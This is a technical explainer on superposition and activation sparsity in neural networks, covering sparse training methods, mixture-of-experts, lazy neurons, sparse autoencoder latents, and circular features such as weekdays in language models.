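For non-negative, equally important features, a ReLU readout and squared error, the property that favors sharing is that two features are seldom large at the same time. More exactly, giving two features opposite directions beats reserving the dimension for one of them if

2 × (average of min(x₁, x₂)²) < the smaller of the two variances.

This condition applies to a readout without biases, and suitable biases can make sharing worthwhile in other cases too. Independent features satisfy the condition when they are rare enough, and mutually exclusive features satisfy it at any frequency. In the sum-of-squares task, which also uses squared error, the corresponding condition for independent features is a kurtosis above 3.

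With a linear readout and squared error, overlap between features' directions lowers the loss only if the features are correlated, no matter how rare they are. This holds for the best solution, but a trained network may have more or less overlap, depending on its weight decay and how long it has trained.

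## Making the network itself sparse, by design or as a by-product of training

Changing a network can alter its activation sparsity, the share of its neurons that are inactive on an input, but not the feature probability p, which is a property of the data. In the four-neuron example, all the neurons are active on every text. A layer of eight neurons, one per feature, would have seven inactive neurons on each of the same texts.

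The eight-neuron layer is much easier to interpret, so researchers have tried to build networks that resemble it. Others have found that ordinary training also leaves many neurons inactive.

### A penalty on the hidden layer

The simplest method uses the penalty from sparse coding. Elhage and colleagues report that adding λ‖h‖₁ to the toy model's loss, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute hidden activations, removes superposition but results in a higher loss. They interpret the penalty as removing features below a certain importance, especially those whose directions don't line up with a neuron.

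A calculation for one rare feature shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose that the feature has importance I, takes uniform values between 0 and 1 when present, and has a direction of length w along a single neuron. With no bias and no other active feature, the hidden activation is wx and the output is w²x. The average cost is

p[I(1 − w²)²/3 + λw/2].

Without a direction, the feature adds pI/3 to the loss. Its rarity doesn't affect whether a direction is worthwhile, because p multiplies the loss in both cases. Even with the best w, the direction is worthwhile only if I is above about 1.38λ. If the direction lies at 45 degrees between two neurons, the two activations sum to 1.41wx, and the threshold rises to about 1.95λ. A feature just above the threshold has w² = 2/3, so its output is a third too low.

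On this account, the penalty removes superposition mainly by removing features. Two rare features that share a neuron with opposite signs are seldom active together, so their total activity, and therefore the penalty, is nearly the same as if they had separate neurons. A penalty too weak to remove either feature can therefore leave them sharing a neuron.

### One active neuron at a time

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several features.

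Their explanation uses a model with one neuron that either fires or doesn't. The data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each followed by a different token. The model's loss is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct token.

If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when it fires and gives the other three tokens a probability of 1/3 each when it doesn't. The loss is zero on a quarter of inputs and ln 3 on the rest, which averages to (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens always remain possible and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss. This isn't superposition, because A and B produce the same activation and no readout could distinguish them.

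The result depends on the loss function. Squared error, which compares the predicted probabilities with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, gives no such advantage:

| The neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Squared error, with errors on A's token counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Cross-entropy falls by the amount of information the neuron's state gives about the next token. A neuron that fires on half of all inputs gives the most information, so in this example the loss also favors a neuron that is active more often. Under squared error, the two options have the same loss when the features are equally important, and the neuron dedicated to A has the lower loss when A matters more.

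Bricken, Templeton and colleagues conclude that architectural changes cannot make language models fully monosemantic, with one feature per neuron, because developers train these models with cross-entropy. Their example by itself supports a narrower claim. Its single neuron is polysemantic because there are more features than states to represent them. With three neurons, at most one of them active, the model could give A, B and C a neuron each, represent D by leaving all three inactive, and reach a loss of zero. Language models probably always have more features than states, though. Elhage and colleagues note that such models contain information about people whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

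### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides the neurons of a layer into blocks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a small router network selects a few experts, and the others do no computation. Developers use this design to get a larger model for the same amount of computation.

Elhage and colleagues predicted that computing only the active neurons would reduce superposition. Sharing neurons between features saves neurons, but computation is the more basic constraint. An ordinary layer computes its German-specific neurons even on French text. If a model computed only its active neurons, it could split a polysemantic neuron into one neuron per feature without extra computation, except on inputs where those features occur together, where sharing would have caused interference anyway.

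Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction in the toy model. They gave it 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions, either in one layer or split among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The single layer represented the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts grew. The single layer also had the lowest loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although models with more experts came closer to it. In a separate experiment with two or three features, the sharp boundaries of the phase diagram became gradual transitions when the model had several experts.

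The result agrees with the prediction, but the comparison differs somewhat from the one the argument calls for. The split models used only four or five of their 20 dimensions on any input, whereas Elhage and colleagues meant models with more neurons in total but equal computation. The features were also independent, so the router had no groups, such as German and French text, to separate.

Real language models do have such groups. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 models, some mixture-of-experts and some ordinary, on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, computer code and prose. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without it, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. One neuron was often nearly enough in the mixture-of-experts models, while ordinary models usually needed several.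 OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than OLMo, an ordinary model with seven times as many active parameters. Models that used a smaller share of their experts also had cleaner neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25 percent.

The method favors the experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the classification. If 90 percent of those tokens have the concept, a classifier that always answers yes gets an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) of 0.95. They also reported only the best expert in the best layer, and a model with many experts has more chances to contain a good one. Neither point explains the whole difference, but both make it hard to say how much of it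 is due to less superposition.

### Sparse connections

Making a network's weights sparse is different from making its activations sparse. If each neuron in a layer copies one number from the layer before, nearly all the weights are zero, yet every neuron can be active on every input. In a mixture-of-experts model, most neurons are inactive on any given token, but almost none of the weights are zero.

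In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the equivalent parts of an ordinary model with the same overall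 loss. The part that closed quotations had nine connections, and its neurons included one that detected quotation marks and one that distinguished single from double.

Gao and colleagues found that as the weights became sparser, so did activity in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. They measured this sparsity by kurtosis because the entries are rarely exactly zero. Some but not all neurons kept the same meaning across the whole training distribution. The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, which isn't true of dense models.

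At a fixed size, models with sparser weights were easier to interpret but, again, less capable. Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

### Neurons that fall silent on their own

All these designs impose sparseness. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), Li, You and colleagues found that it also appears in transformers trained with no penalty on activity. They examined the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which expand their input to more neurons, apply an activation function and shrink the result back down.

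In the language model T5-Base, each block has 3,072 neurons with a ReLU. Before training, about half of them were active on each token, as expected when random weights make positive and negative values equally likely. After training, an average of 2.7 percent were active, or about 83 neurons, with layers ranging from 1.1 to 12 percent. The image model ViT-B/16 averaged 6.3 percent. Wider models had a smaller percentage of active neurons but a larger number of them.

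About 93.5 percent of the neurons in T5's first block were active on less than a tenth of roughly 410,000 tokens, and every neuron fired at least once. The sparsity was therefore not pseudosparseness, in which the same few neurons always fire.

An obvious explanation is that sparse activity reflects sparse structure in text and images. Li and colleagues tested this by training the image model on data without such structure:

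| Training data for the image model | Active neurons after training |
|---|---|
| real images, random labels | under 10% in every layer |
| random pixels in place of images | under 10% in every layer |
| random pixels and labels, never repeated | roughly 10% to 20% in the middle layers, fewer in the first four |

The last test also shows that sparseness can appear even when a model lacks the capacity to memorize its training set. The data affected which layers were sparse and by how much, but every result was far below the initial 50 percent.

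Li and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the training process, and they prove a result about its first steps. Let the activations aᵢ produce the output a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ lists the output weights of neuron i, and let y be the target. For the loss ½‖output − y‖², the slope with respect to an active neuron's activation is

aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + (sum over j ≠ i of aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ)) − vᵢ·y.

At the start of training, the output weights are random with mean zero and unrelated to y, so the last two parts average to zero. The first part is always positive, so on average reducing an active neuron's activation lowers the loss. This is because a neuron with random output weights mostly adds noise to the answer. The same result has been proved for cross-entropy.

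The theorem covers only the start of training, because the output weights soon come to depend on the targets. It also shows only that activations tend to shrink, not that they reach zero. The ReLU probably accounts for the zeros. Once a neuron's input drops below zero on some example, the ReLU's slope there is zero, so that example no longer pushes the neuron back on.

### Noise as a pressure towards sparseness

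Noise can also silence neurons later in training. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct images from copies with added Gaussian noise. The loss contained no sparsity penalty, but the more noise they added, the fewer neurons were active on each image.

This happens because the amount of noise a ReLU passes depends on its input. If the input is far above zero, all the noise passes through to the output. If the input is zero, half of the noise's power passes, and if it is far below zero, almost none does. Averaging the loss over the noise therefore adds three implicit incentives: neurons should be off by default, their inputs should stay far from the threshold, and different neurons should respond to different parts of the data. As expected, the trained neurons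 acquired negative biases. When the inputs were raw pixels, many neurons also developed localized, oriented receptive fields like those from sparse coding.

Training with noise also made activations sparser in a small language model. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues added noise before each MLP block of a three-layer GPT-2 during the first part of training, then removed it. In the three layers, 6, 2 and 13 percent of neurons were active, compared with 17, 18 and 30 percent in a model trained without noise. The two models predicted about equally well.

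Networks with sigmoid or tanh activation functions generally didn't become sparse when trained with noise, because their neurons can also block noise by being fully on. The image classifier AlexNet did become sparse, but the sparseness came from neurons that never fired, and accuracy on new images fell from 82 to about 62 percent.

Few developers add Gaussian noise to a language model's layers, but ordinary training is already noisy. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each update from a small random batch of examples, and larger steps amplify the randomness. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with different step sizes and without explicit regularization such as weight decay. They measured the share of nonzero activations in a layer, counting highly correlated neurons (0.95 or above) as one. In a late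 layer of a DenseNet network, this share was typically 50 to 60 percent with small steps and 10 to 20 percent with large ones.

Their explanation is that large steps keep the training loss fairly high until the step size is reduced, which keeps the updates noisy. They conjecture that this noise reduces the network's sensitivity to its own weights. For a ReLU neuron, the sensitivity is lowest when the neuron is active on few examples. The theory is solid only for a very simple linear model, and a weakness of the measure is that it also falls when neurons become copies of one another. But randomness does seem to be necessary, since large steps computed from the full dataset generally didn't lead to the sparsest solution in the linear model.

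The noise experiments seem to conflict with the lazy-neuron results. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues write that their networks typically did not become sparse without noise, and 66 percent of the neurons in one of their noise-free classifiers were active. In T5, also trained without added noise, only 2.7 percent were active. Their noise-free GPT-2 falls in between, at 17 to 30 percent. The networks differ in size, task and training method, so no single factor explains the gap. Li and colleagues did find that larger transformers are sparser.

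### Polysemantic neurons with capacity to spare

Pressure towards sparse activity can even create polysemantic neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity because it arises by chance, even when every feature could have its own neuron.

An earlier report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, uses a version of the toy model with no biases, an L1 penalty on the hidden layer and at least as many neurons as features. Each training input contains exactly one feature. At the start, every feature has small random weights on all the neurons. The size of feature i's weight on neuron k then changes at a rate proportional to

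(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ,

leaving interference aside. The growth is proportional to the weight's current size, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Large weights therefore pull ahead while small ones shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature. This is usually the neuron that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

In a network with n features and m neurons, two features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m. Half the time, their weights on that neuron have the same sign, and interference pushes at least one of the features off it. In the other half, the signs are opposite, and the output ReLU separates the features perfectly, so both stay. This predicts about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For n = 256, that is 64 polysemantic neurons when m = 256 and 4 when m = 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed with the formula.

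Widening the network is an inefficient remedy because avoiding such collisions takes on the order of n² neurons. The report suggests splitting a polysemantic neuron into two slightly different copies and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will keep one of the features.

Having only one feature per input is a strong assumption. A reader of the report predicted that the effect would largely disappear if features sometimes occurred together, because sharing a neuron would then cause errors. That seems right for common features, but for rare ones the errors are small, and moving a feature to a free neuron would temporarily spread it over two neurons, which raises the L1 penalty. Two rare features could therefore keep sharing a neuron even though separate neurons would be slightly better. A more serious limitation is that developers seldom use an L1 penalty on activations, but Lecomte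 and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity.

### Training without a penalty is not training without pressure

The loss of an ordinary language model has no term for active neurons, but training can still affect how many are active. In networks with ReLUs, the first gradient steps reduce activity, and noise during training can reduce it further. The strength of this effect is harder to judge in current models, because many of them use smooth activation functions that almost never output exactly zero, so sparsity can't be measured by counting zeros. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore examined how well the MLP blocks of such models tolerate sparsification. The potential for effective sparsity grew with model size, which fits the trend in T5.

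The pressure acts only on neurons whose activation function can turn them off. Neither the toy model's hidden layer nor a transformer's residual stream has an activation function of its own, so evidence about MLP neurons doesn't carry over to the residual stream.

Even when a network's neurons are sparse, we can infer little about the features from their sparseness. Li and colleagues obtained sparse neurons by training on random pixels with random labels, where there was nothing to learn. A neuron that is usually inactive may still respond to several unrelated things. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A code fitted to an MLP layer therefore needs more than sparsity to find rare features, because the layer's neurons may already be sparse without separating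 them.

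## The argument that an ordinarily trained network holds sparse structure

Dictionary learning assumes that a network's activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a large set. An ordinary loss has no term that asks for such sums, and the pressures that silence neurons act on individual neurons rather than on directions. The case for the assumption rests on four premises:

1. Many properties of the input are useful for the task, and each is rarely present.
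2. Training rewards a network for representing them.
3. The network represents each property as a direction, and the directions of all the properties present add up.
4. There are more such properties than dimensions.

If the premises hold, h = Wf with a sparse f, as in the four-neuron example. The sparseness comes from the data, and the neurons' activations need not be sparse. "A few directions" means few compared with the full set of directions, such as a hundred out of a million.

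### An early case: word senses

Word vectors were an early example of such sums. Programs like word2vec and GloVe assign each word one vector, a list of numbers chosen so that the vectors of two words predict how often those words occur near each other. Their objectives have no sparsity penalty. A word with several meanings still gets a single vector. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) worked out how that vector relates to the word's meanings.

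Imagine that English had a separate word for each sense of "tie", and that each of these words had its own vector. Arora and colleagues show that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of these sense vectors, with weights equal to the share of occurrences that have each sense. If 60 percent of occurrences refer to clothing and 40 percent to drawn matches, then

v(tie) ≈ 0.6 v(clothing) + 0.4 v(match).

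The proof uses a simple model of text. Each short passage has a topic, represented by a vector c from a Gaussian distribution, and word w appears in the passage with probability proportional to exp(c·v(w)). Under this model, one fixed matrix A converts the average vector of a word's neighbors into the vector of the word itself. Let u₁ be the average for the neighbors of "tie" in the clothing sense, and u₂ the average in the match sense. Over all occurrences the average is 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂, and

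A(0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂) = 0.6Au₁ + 0.4Au₂,

which is the weighted sum of the two sense vectors.

Arora and colleagues tested the prediction with artificial ambiguous words. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the invented words. With 1,000 pairs, the cosine similarity between the trained GloVe vectors and the predicted sums averaged 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

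They then tried to recover the senses from the word vectors alone by running sparse coding on 300-dimensional vectors, with about 2,000 directions and at most five nonzero weights per word. The five directions for "tie" were closest to words for clothing, league seasons, match results, cables and opera singers. The last is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues found that such mistakes were common for the fifth direction. For "spring", the directions included parts of the year, car suspension, flowers and streams.

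Two details suggest that these directions reflect something in the vectors. Runs from different random starts found mostly the same directions. The method allowed negative weights, but most came out positive, as one would expect if a sense can be present or absent but not present to a negative degree.

The researchers chose the limit of five themselves, however, and raising it often added directions that didn't correspond to senses. The dictionary WordNet provides better evidence for sparseness. It lists 704 senses for the 200 ambiguous words in one of their tests, or about 3.5 per word, which is few compared with the number of topics in the language.

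The proof doesn't apply to the hidden layers of a language model. A word vector summarizes all the occurrences of a word, and it is a sum of the word's senses because averaging is linear. An activation vector is computed for a single occurrence, where "tie" usually has one meaning. If several properties add up in that vector, it must be for a different reason.

### Rare words and rare concepts

Word counts support the premise that useful properties are many and rare. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Liu and colleagues found about the same pattern for the tokens of language models. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed the law exactly, only eight tokens would each make up more than 1 percent of a text, and about 98 percent of the vocabulary would have frequencies below one in 10,000.

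Tokens are an easy case, since only one can occupy each position. For concepts, the best-known evidence comes from Anthropic researchers, who in 2024 fitted sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents to a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt and took the five most active latents. A language model then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions specifically identified the concept.

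How often a concept occurred in the text largely predicted whether a dictionary had a latent for it, and larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever became active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such latents, so this frequency was slightly below one in 12 million. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion active latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

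One would expect this rule if concept frequencies follow Zipf's law and the dictionary fills with the most common concepts first. The Nth most common concept then has a frequency proportional to 1/N, so a dictionary of N latents covers concepts down to about that frequency. The Anthropic researchers only speculated about a link to Zipf's law.

These results show that the activations carry information about very rare concepts. They are weaker evidence of which concepts the network represents, because the threshold changed with the size of the dictionary while the network stayed the same. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. A missing latent doesn't mean the information is missing, since several broader latents can identify a concept together.

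Later work suggests that frequency also affects how reliably a dictionary finds a feature. *Position* (2025) reports that feature frequency affects how consistently repeated fits give the same latents, in both synthetic data and language models. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that larger sparse autoencoders, fitted to two text-embedding models, recover more stable features. Some of these features reappear with different training data and in a different model. This makes it less likely that the latents are arbitrary products of one fit, although a stable latent can still have causes other than a feature of the network.

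### Latents that are active much of the time

Sparse autoencoders trained on a network's activations regularly learn some latents that are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. These dense latents don't affect the argument if they are accidents of fitting, but if they represent real features, the premise that features are rare is false for part of what the network represents.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, fitted a sparse autoencoder to activations from layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Some of its latents were dense, meaning active on more than a tenth of tokens. When the researchers removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations and fitted a new autoencoder to what remained, it learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents, the new autoencoder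 learned dense latents again. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An autoencoder's latents can't be negative, so it needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, such as a token's position relative to the middle of a sentence. One of the two is then active on almost every token. Opposite directions belonged to two different rare features in the toy model, but in a sparse autoencoder they can also belong to one feature that is always present, so the geometry alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

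Sun and colleagues could explain some of these latents:

- Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Some respond to words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs, as opposed to words like "the".
- In the last layers, some make the next token more likely to begin with a particular letter.
- Some affect how confident the model is in its prediction, with little direct effect on which token it favors.

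It makes sense for a language model to represent these properties all the time, because every token has a position in its sentence and every prediction has some degree of confidence.

The removal experiment doesn't show whether every dense latent is a dense feature. If a dense latent were a blend of many sparse features, removing its direction would also prevent a new autoencoder from learning that latent. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are blends of this kind.

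Dense latents are few but account for a noticeable part of the activity. At layer 25, the 21 dense latents for initial letters were 20 percent of all dense latents, which implies about 105 in a dictionary of roughly 16,000. Since each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, an average token activates at least ten of them. The first premise should therefore be amended to say that an activation vector may be a sum of a few rare directions plus a contribution from a small set of common ones. A sparsity penalty suits only the rare directions.

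### Why training would keep rare properties

Suppose a property is present on one token in a million, and representing it raises the probability a language model gives the correct next token from 1 to 50 percent. The model's cross-entropy loss on that token falls by ln 50, or about 3.9, but its average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0000039.

Such small gains can add up to a large one. If every token had exactly one of a million properties like this, a network that ignored them all would miss a gain of 3.9 on every token. Rare words also add up. In the 50,000-token vocabulary that follows Zipf's law, tokens beyond the thousand most common make up 34 percent of the text.

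Liu and colleagues' toy model shows the same effect. A layer that represented only the most frequent features had a loss proportional to the total frequency of the features it dropped. Layers of the same width that represented more features in overlapping directions had a lower loss.

In real language models, researchers can test whether a latent affects the output by changing its value. One latent in the Anthropic study responded to errors in code, including a misspelled variable name, a division by zero and an invalid argument, but not to a misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers gave the model correct code and set this latent to three times its usual maximum, the model produced an error message. When they gave it code with a bug and set the latent to a large negative value, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

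The experiment shows that the direction influences the model's predictions. It doesn't measure how much the training loss would rise without the direction, and it pushes the latent well outside its normal range. It also tests only one property, which the researchers found interesting, so it can't show that most rare properties have similar effects.

The more serious objection is that training rewards a network only for representing properties that matter for its task. Representing the sofa that an animal is lying on doesn't help a network sort photographs into cats and dogs, so its last layer may not keep sparse structure that is present in the training images. Predicting the next token of varied text depends on far more properties, so the premise is much more likely to hold for language models than for networks with narrow tasks. Even so, a language model may not represent every property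 that training rewards, because a layer may be too narrow or weight decay too strong.

### When a classifier has to be linear in the causes of its data

A network computes nonlinear functions at every layer, so it isn't obvious why the properties of its input should combine additively in its activations. Klindt and colleagues base an explanation on identifiability theory, which studies when data determine the hidden causes behind them. The field calls these causes latent variables, but they are unrelated to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The main result in their explanation is a theorem that Reizinger and coauthors proved in 2024 for networks trained to classify.

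In a simplified version of the theorem, d causes produce each image, and their values form a unit vector z. An unknown nonlinear process turns z into pixels. The network turns the pixels into an activation vector h, also with d entries, and gives class a the score uₐ·h, where uₐ is a direction learned for that class. The classes are equally common, and the examples of class a cluster around a unit vector cₐ with a density proportional to exp(κcₐ·z). A larger κ means tighter clusters.

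For an image with causes z, the true log-odds of class a over class b are then κ(cₐ − c_b)·z. The network's log-odds are (uₐ − u_b)·h. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two agree on every image, so a perfectly trained network has

(uₐ − u_b)·h = κ(cₐ − c_b)·z for every pair of classes.

If the differences between the centers span all d dimensions, these equations determine h uniquely as a linear function of z. Each cause therefore adds a fixed direction to h, scaled by its value, as the third premise requires. The process that made the pixels and the network are both nonlinear, but the network has to undo the process's nonlinearity to predict the labels well.

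Next-token prediction has a similar form. Each token is a class, the scores are linear in the last activation vector, and the loss is cross-entropy. The analogy covers only the last layer, though, because the equations don't constrain layers that are followed by more nonlinear computation.

The theorem's assumptions limit how much it can support the four-premise argument:

| The theorem assumes | The four-premise argument needs |
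|---|---|
| as many causes as dimensions | more properties than dimensions |
| causes on a sphere, where typically none is zero | properties that are usually absent |
| a network at the exact minimum of the loss | a network after ordinary training |
| a task that depends on every cause | a reward for most of the properties |

The conflict over dimensions is the most serious. If h has fewer than d entries, the left side of the equation can't vary in as many independent ways as the right side, so no network satisfies it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a layer in superposition. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and the one between dense and sparse causes. In the abstract of the published version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues write that the theory establishes that classifiers recover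 features up to linear mixing. This summary omits the conditions, so it is stronger than the theorem.

The result still helps explain how linear structure can arise in a nonlinear network that nobody designed to have it. It is an open question whether the same pressure produces roughly additive representations when there are more causes than dimensions. The evidence on this comes from experiments such as the elephant and the pink ball.

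### Circles in place of lines

The third premise is that the network represents each property along a line, so it can represent only how strongly the property is present. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for properties that need more than one dimension.

They needed a definition that excludes pairs of unrelated features, because any two such features span a plane. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it either into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. Dog breeds are such a mixture if each breed has its own direction. A continuous circle is irreducible because its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are not independent (one determines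 the other up to its sign) and both are nonzero almost everywhere.

Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

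The researchers then tested whether language models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. At the token for the starting day, they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's output toward the new day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation vector did.

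These findings change the third premise without removing the sparse sum. Engels and colleagues propose

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each fᵢ may now be a short list of numbers and Vᵢ is a matrix with one column for each number. Most of the fᵢ are still zero on any input, because most text doesn't mention a weekday. The number of such features may also be small. The three circles in GPT-2 were among 1,000 groups of latents, and Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few that they could interpret.

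Circles matter more for what a sparse autoencoder finds. Each latent represents one direction, but with enough latents the autoencoder can approximate a circle by spacing their directions around it and activating only the nearest one. With 7 evenly spaced latents, the squared error is at most 19 percent of the input vector's squared length. With 100, it is at most 0.1 percent. The code is very sparse in both cases, although the network has one circular feature rather than 7 or 100 separate features.

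### Seven points or a ring

Researchers now disagree about whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activations toward the next day, and "very early" moved them toward the day before. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and concluded in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the circle behaves like seven separate points.

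Researchers fitted a smooth curve through the activations for the seven days of the week and moved an early layer's activation along it at constant speed. The model's output changed in seven steps, staying nearly constant near each day and shifting quickly in between. Stating the time of day moved activations around the circle of days by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

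To test whether the model used these small shifts, Gupta and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation up to halfway to a neighboring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size outside the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation toward the center of the circle, along the line for one of the days, so it didn't fill the gaps either.

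If these results are right, the weekdays fit the original third premise fairly well. They are seven features that never occur together on one token, their directions overlap in a plane, and a negative bias can remove the interference between neighboring days.

Gupta and colleagues are cautious about generalizing this result, because weekdays are a discrete concept and their names contribute to the step pattern through the model's output scores. They leave color, which varies continuously and would be a harder test, for future work. Their experiments are also consistent with the finding that models use the plane of the circle to calculate with days.

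### When adding directions loses information

A sum of fixed directions for individual features can lose information about how those features are combined. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a picture with a blue triangle and a red square. Adding the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same vector as it would for a picture with a blue square and a red triangle. A network that distinguishes the two pictures must represent which color goes with which shape in some other way. It could have additional directions for combinations such as "blue triangle". The representation would then still be a sum, but it would need many more features.

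The network could also use directions whose meaning depends on context. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of dense latents in Gemma that tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. They steered the model along such directions and used a language model to judge which of the two topics the resulting text was closer to. The judge rated 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when given examples of the topics from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when given examples from other texts. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these latents have one general meaning that is hard to describe. If the meaning does change with context, the activations may still be sums of directions, but a dictionary with one label per direction would misdescribe them.

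### Counting the features

The output layer of a language model has more directions than dimensions. It assigns a direction to every token and scores each token by taking the dot product of its direction with the last activation vector. Vocabularies often have more than 50,000 tokens, while the activation vector has at most a few thousand dimensions in most models.

Liu and colleagues measured these directions in four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After rescaling all directions to length 1, they found that the average squared overlap between two of them was roughly 1/m. This is close to the least possible. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the average can't be below

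(n − m) / (m(n − 1)),

which is 0.00098 for 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. But directions chosen at random would also average 1/m, or 0.001. The measurement shows that the tokens spread over the available dimensions, and doesn't show that training found a particularly good arrangement.

In Liu and colleagues' toy model, if every feature has a direction and the directions overlap, the loss is inversely proportional to the layer's width for a wide range of feature frequencies. If the layer drops the rarer features, the loss depends on how common those features are. For 50,000 tokens that follow Zipf's law, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce the dropped share of the text only from 34 to 28 percent.

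In the real models, the part of the loss that depends on size was proportional to 1/m^0.91, so doubling the width reduced it by about 47 percent. This is much closer to the prediction for overlapping features, but it is not decisive because larger models are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the trend combines the effects of width and depth. They also cite a different toy model, in which loss falls in inverse proportion to width because many noisy parameters perform the same task and their errors average out.

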